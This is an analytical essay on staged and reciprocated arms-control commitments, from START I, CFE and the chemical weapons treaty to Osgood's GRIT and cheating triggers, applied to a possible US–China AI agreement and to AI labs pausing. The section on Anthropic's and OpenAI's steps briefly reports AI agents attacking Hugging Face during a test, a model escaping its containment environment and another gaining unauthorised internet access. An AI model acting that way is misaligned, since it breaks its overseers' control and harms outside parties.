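Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. First steps of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd had predicted. But the effect was much weaker than in the model, and many pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also hurt cooperation more than it would have if a well-chosen first step could overcome it. Heads of government may behave differently from experimental subjects, but the results suggest that a single well-designed step between Washington and Beijing would provide only modest reassurance.

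The theories lead to different schedules. In the examples from Lockwood and Thomas, steps shrink over time because less future cooperation remains to deter cheating at each one. When the main problem is uncertainty about intentions, steps should start small and grow.

### Three treaty schedules

Three arms treaties that entered into force in the 1990s divided their reductions into steps. START I limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of both Cold War blocs. The Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy all their chemical weapons. The deadlines in the table run from each treaty's entry into force.

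| Treaty | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I, ceilings on missiles and bombers / warheads | 2,100 / 9,150 by month 36 | 1,900 / 7,950 by month 60 | 1,600 / 6,000 by month 84 | None |
| CFE, share of required reductions | 25% by month 16 | 60% by month 28 | 100% by month 40 | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, share of the main stockpile | 1% by year 3 | 20% by year 5 | 45% by year 7 | 100% by year 10 |

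In all three schedules the largest cut comes last, which fits the theory of growing steps. The negotiators also had practical reasons for this order, since it takes years to build a plant that can burn nerve gas safely.

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* gives the text of START I, which has both sides reduce their warheads in three phases, meeting the same ceilings at the same time. The Soviet Union declared 10,271 warheads in 1990. If the only deadline had come at the end of the seven-year reduction period described in NTI's *START I Treaty*, the United States could have cut to 6,000 early while the Soviet Union still had more than 10,000. With three phases, a country that met the second ceiling of 7,950 and then secretly stopped would have had about a third more warheads than a rival that went down to 6,000.

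Both sides met the final limits by the December 2001 deadline. The treaty lasted 15 years, so inspections continued for eight years after the last step and each side still had something to lose by cheating. However, the reductions were only partly irreversible, because the parties had to destroy missile silos, submarine launch tubes and bombers but could store the warheads they removed.

The CFE treaty set its targets as percentages because the two sides had to destroy such different numbers of weapons. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had to destroy more than 34,600, so its first 25 per cent was about 8,650, far more than NATO's. The three phases ended within 40 months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. By the end of the second phase, the parties had made more than 70 per cent of all reductions, about 35,000 weapons, when the treaty required 60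 per cent. Western countries tended to move faster than Eastern ones.

The last step caused more trouble. In November 1995 Russia had more equipment than the treaty allowed in the northern and southern flank zones, where special limits were meant to make it harder for either side to encircle the other. Russia was fighting a war in Chechnya, inside the southern zone. In 1996 the other parties loosened the flank rules rather than abandon the treaty. Before it signed, the Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. Those weapons could be moved back, so the transfers gave the other parties less security than destroying the weapons would have.

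The Chemical Weapons Convention had the smallest first step and the worst record of meeting its deadlines. Its rules on the order of destruction are meant to keep any member from becoming less secure during the process, and to bring large and small stockpiles closer together in size. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and missed even the first deadline, to destroy 1 per cent by 2000, because it was short of money and had no destruction plant in operation. The United States, with about 28,000 tonnes, met the first two deadlines but needed extensions for the others. The convention allowed no extensions beyond April 2012, by which time the United States had destroyed about 90 per cent of its stockpile and Russia about 62 per cent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

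By 2001 the United States had destroyed over a fifth of its chemical weapons and Russia almost none. Although the United States, as the faithful party, appeared badly exposed, it kept destroying its weapons because it had already decided to give them up and did not depend on them to deter a Russian attack. It might have reacted differently if the weapons had been central to its defence.

Russia's failure also complicates Kydd's idea of a revealing step. The idea works only if hostility is the main reason to refuse, but Russia missed a very easy first deadline because it was poor and badly organised. An AI commitment could have the same problem, since a country that registered its data centres late might be hiding some of them, or its officials might not know where all the chips are.

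### A staged path to an AI agreement

The most detailed staged plan for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would stop development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An appendix outlines how the United States and China might reach such an agreement. It takes effect in the fourth stage, and two later stages cover what follows. The plan is a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, so it is unfair to fault it for missing details, but it does show where the difficult step lies.

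In stage one, the two heads of state issue a joint declaration renouncing certain uses of AI and promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks and hospitals. Both governments begin to track chips and research, make limited declarations of what they find, and fund work on verification. A faithful party risks little in the AI race, since it can still train whatever it likes. But it gives up an option to attack that its rival may secretly keep, and if it is attacked, it may not be able to prove who was responsible or whether AI was involved.

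Stage two adds yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems and secure communication channels between senior officials. Each side would disclose the purpose, capabilities and hardware of these systems, and the location and size of its data centres. It would not hand over algorithms or model weights (a trained model's parameters). Both would also announce major training runs and deployments in advance. The September 2026 incident channel resembles the proposed communication channels, but the two governments have announced nothing like the disclosures.

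The main risk in stage two is that one side lists all its sites and the other leaves some out. The honest side would have given its rival a list of places to spy on, sabotage or bomb, and could not take the information back. The two governments could limit the loss by each disclosing a few sites at a time and checking the other's batch against satellite images. The loss is probably modest anyway, because each government presumably already knows about many of the other's largest data centres.

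In stage three, the two sides negotiate the limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets during the tests. A government could also drag out the negotiations while its laboratories catch up, but the other side's laboratories would be working too, since neither side has to stop training large models yet.

In stage four, all the agreement's measures take effect, including a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrictions on research, and the transfer of almost all AI chips to monitored sites. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow. A country that complied would go from no limit on its training to a limit well below what its companies had done years earlier. If its rival cheated, only the rival would still be developing frontier models. This is by far the largest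 jump in exposure, and the plan describes the transition in a single line. In the earlier example, this would mean that the gain from cheating stays close to zero for three stages, then rises to near the full 100.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They see a reason not to wait, because they expect an agreement to become harder to verify as chips spread, supply chains loosen and AI starts to speed up its own development. A long series of careful steps could therefore finish after the technology has advanced too far for the plan to work.

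One part of stage four does have its own schedule. Governments would start monitoring clusters of chips in order of size, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022:

| Clusters under monitoring | Deadline | Time the smallest of them would need for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 chips | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 chips | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 chips | Day 100 | 117 days |
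| Over 16 chips | Year 2 | 2 years |

This order starts with the largest clusters rather than the smallest because most chips are in a few very large clusters, which are both the easiest to find and the quickest to use for a forbidden run. Each group's deadline comes at about the time when its smallest cluster could finish such a run, or slightly before. Larger clusters in the group could finish sooner. For example, a cluster of 5,000 chips would need little more than two days, so its owner could complete several runs before Day 10. These runs would matter little, because each would be smaller than the run behind DeepSeek-R1, but a large cluster that its owner never declared would matter much more.

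### Dividing the large step

Negotiators could try to divide stage four by lowering the limit on training runs gradually. Both sides might first agree not to exceed the largest run so far, then reduce the limit tenfold every six months, with inspections in between. This would protect a faithful party much less than START I's falling ceilings did, because a cheating AI developer would still have its chips. It could break the third limit and go straight back to a run of the original size, whereas a country that broke START's third ceiling would still have lacked the silos it had destroyed to meet the first two. The gain from cheating would grow with every reduction, as in the example where the fourth step failed.

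Steps in hardware would work better. Each side could move 25 per cent of its chips to monitored sites, then 60 per cent, then all of them, as CFE members did with their reductions. A cheater could then secretly train only on the chips it had not yet moved, because the other side would immediately see it seize the others. Equal percentages would still leave the larger country with more unmonitored chips until the last step, so China might prefer ceilings in absolute numbers. Moving the first 25 per cent would also reveal little about a side's intentions if its companies had that many old chips to spare. A quarter of a large country's chips may be enough for a frontier training run, so this schedule might not reduce exposure much until the last stages.

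Some acts cannot be split into steps. A company cannot release a model's weights a little at a time and take them back if its rival fails to follow, because anyone may have copied them. For such cases, Schelling advised attaching the commitment to the preparations, even harmless ones. Before a very large training run, a developer has to gather chips, connect them and secure a power supply. An agreement could limit each of these steps, and the other side could respond to a suspicious power line instead of waiting for a finished model.

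Schelling also saw how a cheater could exploit small steps. If the only response to a breach is to end the agreement, a party can break it a little at a time, so that no single breach seems to justify ending it. An agreement split into small steps therefore also needs small penalties.

The institute's plan also has a last-step problem. In stage five, the world works on making superintelligence safe, and in stage six it puts the solutions into practice. If governments thought that stage six was close, and that whoever built superintelligence first would gain a lasting advantage, they would have little reason to value cooperation afterwards, so they would be most tempted to cheat just as the agreement was about to succeed. The plan keeps its safety and coordination mechanisms in place through stage six, but this would help only if both governments expected those mechanisms to still constrain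 a country that had superintelligence.

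## Moving first and waiting for the rival to match

In Schelling's Red Cross bargain, one side still has to pay the first instalment. Two hostile governments may each be willing only to go second, in which case nothing happens. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a limited step, takes it without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next step is larger. Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

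### Osgood's rules

Osgood wanted the first mover to convince a suspicious rival without becoming vulnerable to it. Later writers number his rules in slightly different ways, but they come to this:

- Announce the general policy first, so that the rival does not mistake the first step for a trick.
- Announce each step publicly before taking it, with a date.
- Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how.
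- Carry out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
- Choose steps that the rival can check for itself.
- Continue with small steps for a while even if the rival does not respond.
- Keep enough nuclear and conventional strength to retaliate against an attack.
- If the rival takes advantage of a step, push back just enough to restore the earlier position.
- Take larger steps if the rival responds, and keep them small or stop if it does not.
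- Spread the steps over different subjects and regions, so that no single area becomes weak.

A first mover is somewhat exposed even if nobody cheats, because its rival has promised nothing. It can lose whatever the step gives up while it waits for the rival to respond and while it restarts. Unlike a party to a treaty, it can decide in advance how long to wait.

### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

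Tit-for-tat is a simpler strategy that also rewards cooperation. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport entered it in a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won. In Axelrod's game, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A player who cooperates alone earns 0, and the other earns 5.

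Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never stop. But if they are already in an arms race, each copies the other's last hostile move, and both score 1 point a round forever. Osgood designed GRIT for this situation. If one player cooperates anyway, it loses 1 point for each unanswered step but gains 2 points a round once the rival matches. Three unanswered steps would lose it 3 points and ten rounds of cooperation would gain it 20, so the attempt is worth making if the chance that the rival will match is above 15 per cent.

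The calculation leaves out what the rival gains. Each time the rival exploits a step, it earns 5 points while the first mover earns 0, so after three steps it is 15 points ahead. Countries competing for military advantage care about that gap, so they would want smaller steps or better odds.

Tit-for-tat players also handle mistakes badly. When two of them play each other, a single mistake sets off a long exchange of retaliation. If both occasionally make mistakes, they cooperate only about half the time in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Under GRIT, a first mover tolerates a few disappointing responses, which makes a single misunderstanding less harmful but gives a cheater more time.

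### Laboratory tests

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick published an early test of Osgood's idea in 1968. Students played an arms-race game in which they could convert missiles into factories. Some faced a programmed opponent that matched their previous choice, and others faced one that disarmed slightly more than they had. Students cooperated more with either program than with each other, but the more generous program did little better than the matching one.

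Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues at Ohio University ran a series of experiments between 1976 and 1988. Typically, a student played repeated rounds against a simulated opponent that announced it would cooperate, invited the student to do the same, and kept its word. The results supported most of Osgood's rules. Announcements helped when the opponent did what it had announced, and a conciliatory opponent did better if it could also retaliate. Thomas Harford and Leonard Solomon had found in 1967 that players cooperated more with an opponent that began harshly and then cooperated than with one that cooperated from the start.

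Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber later tested patience when signals are unreliable by having 384 people play repeated games, with a seven-in-eight chance of another round each time. In the main versions, a computer reversed one intended move in eight. In games where players could gain by cooperating, the successful strategies did not retaliate after a first bad move, and many returned to cooperation after punishing a bad move. That supports Osgood's advice to continue for a while without a response.

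These students risked a few dollars and usually saw the other player's move at once, but a government may wait months to find out whether its rival has matched a step. Yoder and Haynes found that first steps had a weak effect, which is another reason not to expect too much from them.

### Kennedy's test suspension, 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed it and said that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link on 20 June and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. In October Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

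The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described the sequence in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a real-world trial of the theory. He thought it had reduced tension, but noted that most of the moves were symbolic. The United States lost little by suspending tests, because its scientists still had plenty of data from the 1962 tests to study. Kennedy could also keep testing underground, and would have learned of a Soviet atmospheric test almost immediately.

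It is hard to tell how much of the Soviet response the speech caused. Kennedy announced in the speech that Moscow had already agreed to high-level test-ban talks, so at least one apparent response came before the step. The Cuban missile crisis eight months earlier had frightened both governments, and the Soviet quarrel with China gave Khrushchev another reason to improve relations with Washington. Kennedy may have picked a moment when Khrushchev already wanted to cooperate. Even so, the step was small and visible and gave up little, so it let both leaders act quickly on their wish to cooperate.

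### Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times, but the Reagan administration refused to join. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that verification was inadequate, and that the United States had to test as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet pause.

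Gorbachev followed many of Osgood's rules. He announced a halt to nuclear testing, kept to it, and continued even though the United States did not follow. But he asked for one particular response, which American officials believed would harm their side much more than the halt harmed his. In December 1986 his government said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

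The Soviet Union therefore lost almost 19 months of testing, but its test site was ready and it resumed testing within about three weeks. The moratorium also had some influence outside the White House. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, though Congress dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October. American scientists set up earthquake sensors near the Soviet test site in 1986, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites. Better relations may have led to the 1988 measurements without the moratorium.

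### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92

The largest matching moves came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. The navy would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Negotiating a treaty to cover all this would probably have taken years.

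Neither side could inspect the other's warheads. Nobody abroad knew how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had in 1991; outside estimates ranged from about 13,000 to 22,000. Russia later said it had cut the arsenal by three-quarters. In 2004 the American official Stephen Rademaker said Russia had not fully carried out its pledges on ground-launched weapons, and the Russian foreign ministry replied that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The United States was still raising the issue in its compliance reports more than 15 years later.

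The United States probably lost little from any Russian failure to match its step. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so American commanders had few uses left for nuclear artillery in Europe. Bush also worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke up, and wanted them in secure storage quickly. As with its chemical weapons, the United States wanted to take its own step anyway, so matching worked well enough without verification.

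### Anthropic's steps and OpenAI's response

In September 2026 the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. He gave two reasons. AI was helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. His plan has three steps:

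1. Companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

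Only the first step bound Anthropic alone. It makes sense to start there, because evaluators inside a company could later check whether that company was keeping a promise to slow down. The step also reduces speed only a little.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly the same day that they agreed (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026), but Washington and Beijing did not take up the proposal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the evaluator commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026) and accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

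The sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. It also reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

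| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with deep access | Committed in September; had begun working with them by November | Promised a match in September; announced agreements with four organisations in November |
| Delay in training | At least six weeks, from November | Pauses in August and September, after problems with its own models |
| Wait before using a new model for AI research | 14 days, as an experiment | No public match apparent by early December |
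| Common limits on progress | Supports legislation | Proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become |

The clearest match is in the access OpenAI and Anthropic give to outside evaluators, although the terms differ. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can request delays in publication. Under those in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic can require only narrow redactions.

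OpenAI probably did not pause its training to match a rival. Like Khrushchev in 1963, it had its own reasons to slow down both times. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause on 18 August, almost a month before Amodei's first essay. That pause followed a model's escape from the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early signs that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Lotz reported that the September delay followed another model's unauthorised access to the internet.

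Anthropic's training delay also falls short of Osgood's rule that others should be able to check each step. Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. One reply was that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could give a better answer if they have access to the training schedule and can publish what they find.

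The steps may also be too small to persuade anyone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, used a forecasting model to estimate their effects. His median estimate was that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, mostly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. He estimated that a 14-day wait for each new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of almost all office work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. These forecasts are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic risks very little, so a rival learns little about how much Anthropic would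 give up.

### Should the leader pause first?

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but several writers want one company, or the United States, to go much further than he has. The blogger Scott Alexander attacked that idea in *Against SURA*, published around the start of November 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes a definition under which companies, employees and countries that worry about AI should stop even if they expect everyone else to continue.

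Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, according to a later reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. If both fail, he objects to a careful company stopping alone. He argues that a careful company with a lead can delay a dangerous model while it works on safety, but if it has already stopped, a less careful company will get to such a model first. He compares this to a country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that a close race would push the companies that caught up into riskier choices.

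Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller research on capabilities. The company defines the pause itself, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. If others do not follow, it resumes training. It still has the staff to do so, because they moved to alignment and products instead of leaving, and their alignment work is useful whether or not anyone matches the pause.

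Being able to resume after a failed pause can greatly reduce how confident a company needs to be that its rival will match. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company leads and 60 per cent if another does. If a mutual pause would raise the chance to 95 per cent, the careful company should stop for good only when the chance of a match is above 57 per cent. If it can resume after a failed pause with a slightly smaller lead, and the chance of success falls only to 78 per cent, the pause is worthwhile above about 12 per cent. The 95 and 78 per cent figures are only illustrations, and the 12 per cent threshold depends heavily on the 78. If the company permanently lost its lead by pausing, the threshold would be back near 57 per cent.

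Alexander could reply that the lead will be worth more later. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises Alexander's fallback plan as having safety-minded companies widen their lead now and pause together just before AI becomes dangerously powerful. Safety work would then focus on the systems that matter most. Buterin objects that these companies would be racing because they believe they are the good side. If every company or country reasoned this way, none would slow down. The plan also has the last-step problem, because it puts the pause when the temptation to cheat is greatest.

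Irving argues that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous, strategic evidence, so a promise to pause under certain conditions is not necessarily easier to obtain than a pause. But his own design has a similar problem, because the company that pauses would have to judge ambiguous evidence when it decides whether others have followed. Its managers could declare the pause a failure too early because they want to compete, or wait too long because they have told the public that the pause matters. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that a stopped AI effort would stay stopped for an extremely long time, which seems right given how much money is at stake. Resuming too early may therefore be the more common mistake.

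Lifland applies the idea to the United States. He wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China appears determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe will require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so an American slowdown cannot be enough by itself.

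The harm from an unmatched pause depends on the size of that lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States leads by nine months, stops entirely for three and needs one more to restart while China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to five months. A second failed attempt would leave one month. The loss could be smaller if Chinese developers learn partly from new American models, since a pause would give them fewer to learn from. It would be larger if the pause also delayed AI tools that were speeding up American research.

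A pause by one company would set the United States back less than a national pause, but it would also give Beijing less reason to respond. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google continued, the most advanced American AI would keep improving, and Chinese officials could reasonably say they had seen no American restraint. For China to match a pause, Washington or all the leading American companies together would probably have to go first.

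### What would count as a match by China

A pause that will end unless China matches it requires a way to check whether China has done so. When Kennedy and Gorbachev each paused nuclear testing, they could easily check whether their rival had stopped too, because nuclear explosions are easy to detect, but an AI training run leaves much weaker traces.

| Possible Chinese response | What outsiders could observe | How it could mislead them |
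|---|---|---|
| A statement by China's leaders | The text | Words cost little, and the two governments' accounts may differ |
| A company delays a new model | No release on the expected date | The company may lack chips or have technical trouble, and can keep training |
| Regulators stop approving more capable models | A published order and fewer releases | A company could still train and use the models internally |
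| Large clusters stop training | Power use and heat at known sites, though serving customers can look similar | Training could continue at undeclared sites |
| Companies admit independent evaluators | The evaluators' reports | Evaluators may see only part of a company, or only the companies that cooperate |

An order from Chinese regulators would be better evidence than a company's delay, because it would show that the government had made a decision. The regulators have a way to impose one, since they already require companies to register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. But neither an order nor a delay would show that training had stopped. To check that, the United States would need some access to data centres or to evaluators it trusted, and China would presumably ask for the same.

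An identical pause would also affect each side differently. If both stopped, the United States would keep its lead and China would give up the chance to close it. Chinese officials might see a matching pause as a promise to stay behind, much as American officials in 1985 saw Gorbachev's moratorium as a request to give up something they needed more than he did. Osgood's rule lets the rival choose its own response, so China could instead offer to limit the release of its most capable models' weights or to admit evaluators. American officials would then have to decide whether that was worth as much as a pause in training.

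Before starting a three-month pause, for example, the United States could publish a list of acceptable responses, at least one of which China would have to carry out by the tenth week, and name the officials who would judge the evidence. China would then know what would extend the pause, and American companies would know when they might resume. The list would also make it easier for China to do only the minimum required, so the first extension should be short.

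## Triggers that release a party when the other cheats

A country that pauses on its own can decide when to resume, but once two countries have agreed to hold back together, each needs a rule for when the other's cheating releases it from its commitment. Such a rule, called a reciprocity trigger, has four parts: the event that sets it off, the body that decides whether the event has happened, the response it permits, and the way back to compliance.

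Suppose two countries cap their training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and one exceeds the cap by 50%. An automatic, proportionate trigger would raise the other's cap by 50% as soon as inspectors reported the run. A discretionary trigger with complete release would let the other government study the evidence and then either keep the agreement or drop it. The automatic trigger removes most of the time spent deciding how to respond, which better inspections and larger reserves cannot do, but it also removes the chance to forgive a mistake.

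### What should follow detection

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in "After Detection—What?" (January 1961) that a country may cheat even if it expects to be caught, as long as it thinks it can avoid or absorb the response. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had already listed four possible consequences of a detected breach. World opinion may turn against the cheater, or the injured country may react politically, restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further than that.

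Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that restoring the military situation is also a weak deterrent. A cheater gains if it escapes notice, and if caught it only returns to where it would have been. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If undetected cheating gains 10 and the response to detected cheating cancels the gain, a cheater with a 90 per cent chance of detection still expects to gain 1. The response therefore has to leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Iklé wanted the injured country to rearm beyond the earlier level, but this meant paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race, so a rival may doubt that any government would do it.

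Models of trade agreements can help estimate how severe a response must be. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) models two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other abandons the agreement for some number of periods. Abandoning it for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut. Even a threat to abandon it forever can enforce a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. The cheater must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to the other side.

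The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others think that most breaches come from vague texts, weak administration or changed circumstances. They think it is usually better to solve the problem together, because retaliation over a minor breach may set off a long exchange of reprisals. Russia's late destruction of its chemical weapons fits this account well. Downs and colleagues reply that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence of how a demanding treaty would fare without enforcement. A cap that stopped both countries' best AI laboratories would be very demanding.

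### The false-alarm problem

The tariff model assumes that each side sees what the other does. If monitoring is unreliable, a trigger can also punish a country that has kept its word.

In a simple example, two countries agree to limit their AI training, and each gains 10 a quarter compared with racing. With a discount factor of 0.95 a quarter, an agreement that lasted forever would be worth 200 to each. A country that cheats for one quarter gains an extra 12. Monitors raise an alarm in 60 per cent of quarters when one side cheats and in 10 per cent when neither does. Cheating once therefore raises the chance of an alarm by 50 percentage points, so the expected loss from cheating is half of what the cheater loses when an alarm is raised.

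| Response | Value to each side if neither cheats | Expected cost of cheating once | Is a gain of 12 tempting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm ends the agreement for good | 69 | 33 | No |
| One alarm suspends it for a year | 148 | 13 | No |
| One alarm suspends it for a quarter | 183 | 4 | Yes |
| Two alarms in a row end it for good | 172 | 7 after a quarter without an alarm | Yes |

The harshest trigger deters cheating easily but ends the agreement after ten quarters on average, even if both sides always comply. A one-quarter suspension keeps the agreement in force most of the time but makes cheating worthwhile. Waiting for a second alarm lets a rival cheat after every quiet quarter and comply after every alarm. The year-long suspension works best of the four, although it leaves the agreement in force only about 70 per cent of the time.

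Better monitoring allows a milder trigger. If false alarms fell from 10 to 2 per cent, a suspension of three quarters would be enough, and the agreement would be worth about 190 to each side.

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter found the same pattern in a model of cartels. Firms that cannot see each other's sales start a price war whenever the market price falls too far, even though no firm has cheated. If they forgave every suspicious fall in price, cheating would be profitable. Governments face the same difficulty. A government that privately believes an alarm is false will want to overlook it, and its rival may come to rely on that, which is a reason to make the suspension automatic.

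A trigger has to allow for several kinds of mistake. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, list deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Problems of control matter for AI because a company or a military unit may break a limit without its government's approval. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) adds misidentification to false alarms and missed attacks. In a misidentification, the defender sees a real attack but blames the wrong attacker. A hidden training run in a third country could lead to this mistake if Washington could not tell whether a Chinese company or somebody else had rented the chips.

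*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) shows that a more ambiguous system can be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. For example, one system might prove 20 per cent of violations and find no trace of the rest. Another might prove half of them and return unclear evidence on most of the others and on some innocent activity. Officials would find the second system more frustrating, but it would deter more cheating if the trigger responded only to proof.

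Misperception is also a problem for proportionate responses. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke simulated arms races between states with biased views of each other's moves. They thought it would be historically naive to assume a smaller bias than they did, and found that a larger one made bargaining through actions almost impossible. To see why, suppose each side overestimates the other's retaliation by 20 per cent and matches its estimate. A response of 100 then leads to one of 120, then 144. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the size of each response into the agreement, so that neither side has to estimate it.

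### Naval escalator clauses, 1930–38

The naval treaties of the 1930s contained several kinds of trigger. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not accept those limits, and Britain worried that they would build more. Article 21, known as the escalator clause, let any of the three countries exceed its limits if it judged that construction by an outside power had materially affected its security. That country had to tell the other two how far it would exceed them and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers it was due to scrap. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States* lists the diplomatic exchanges through which all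 three countries kept extra ships that year.

Japan left the next round of negotiations, so the second London treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of March 1936, mainly bound Britain, the United States and France. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a 14-inch calibre. Two of its triggers concerned what Japan might do.

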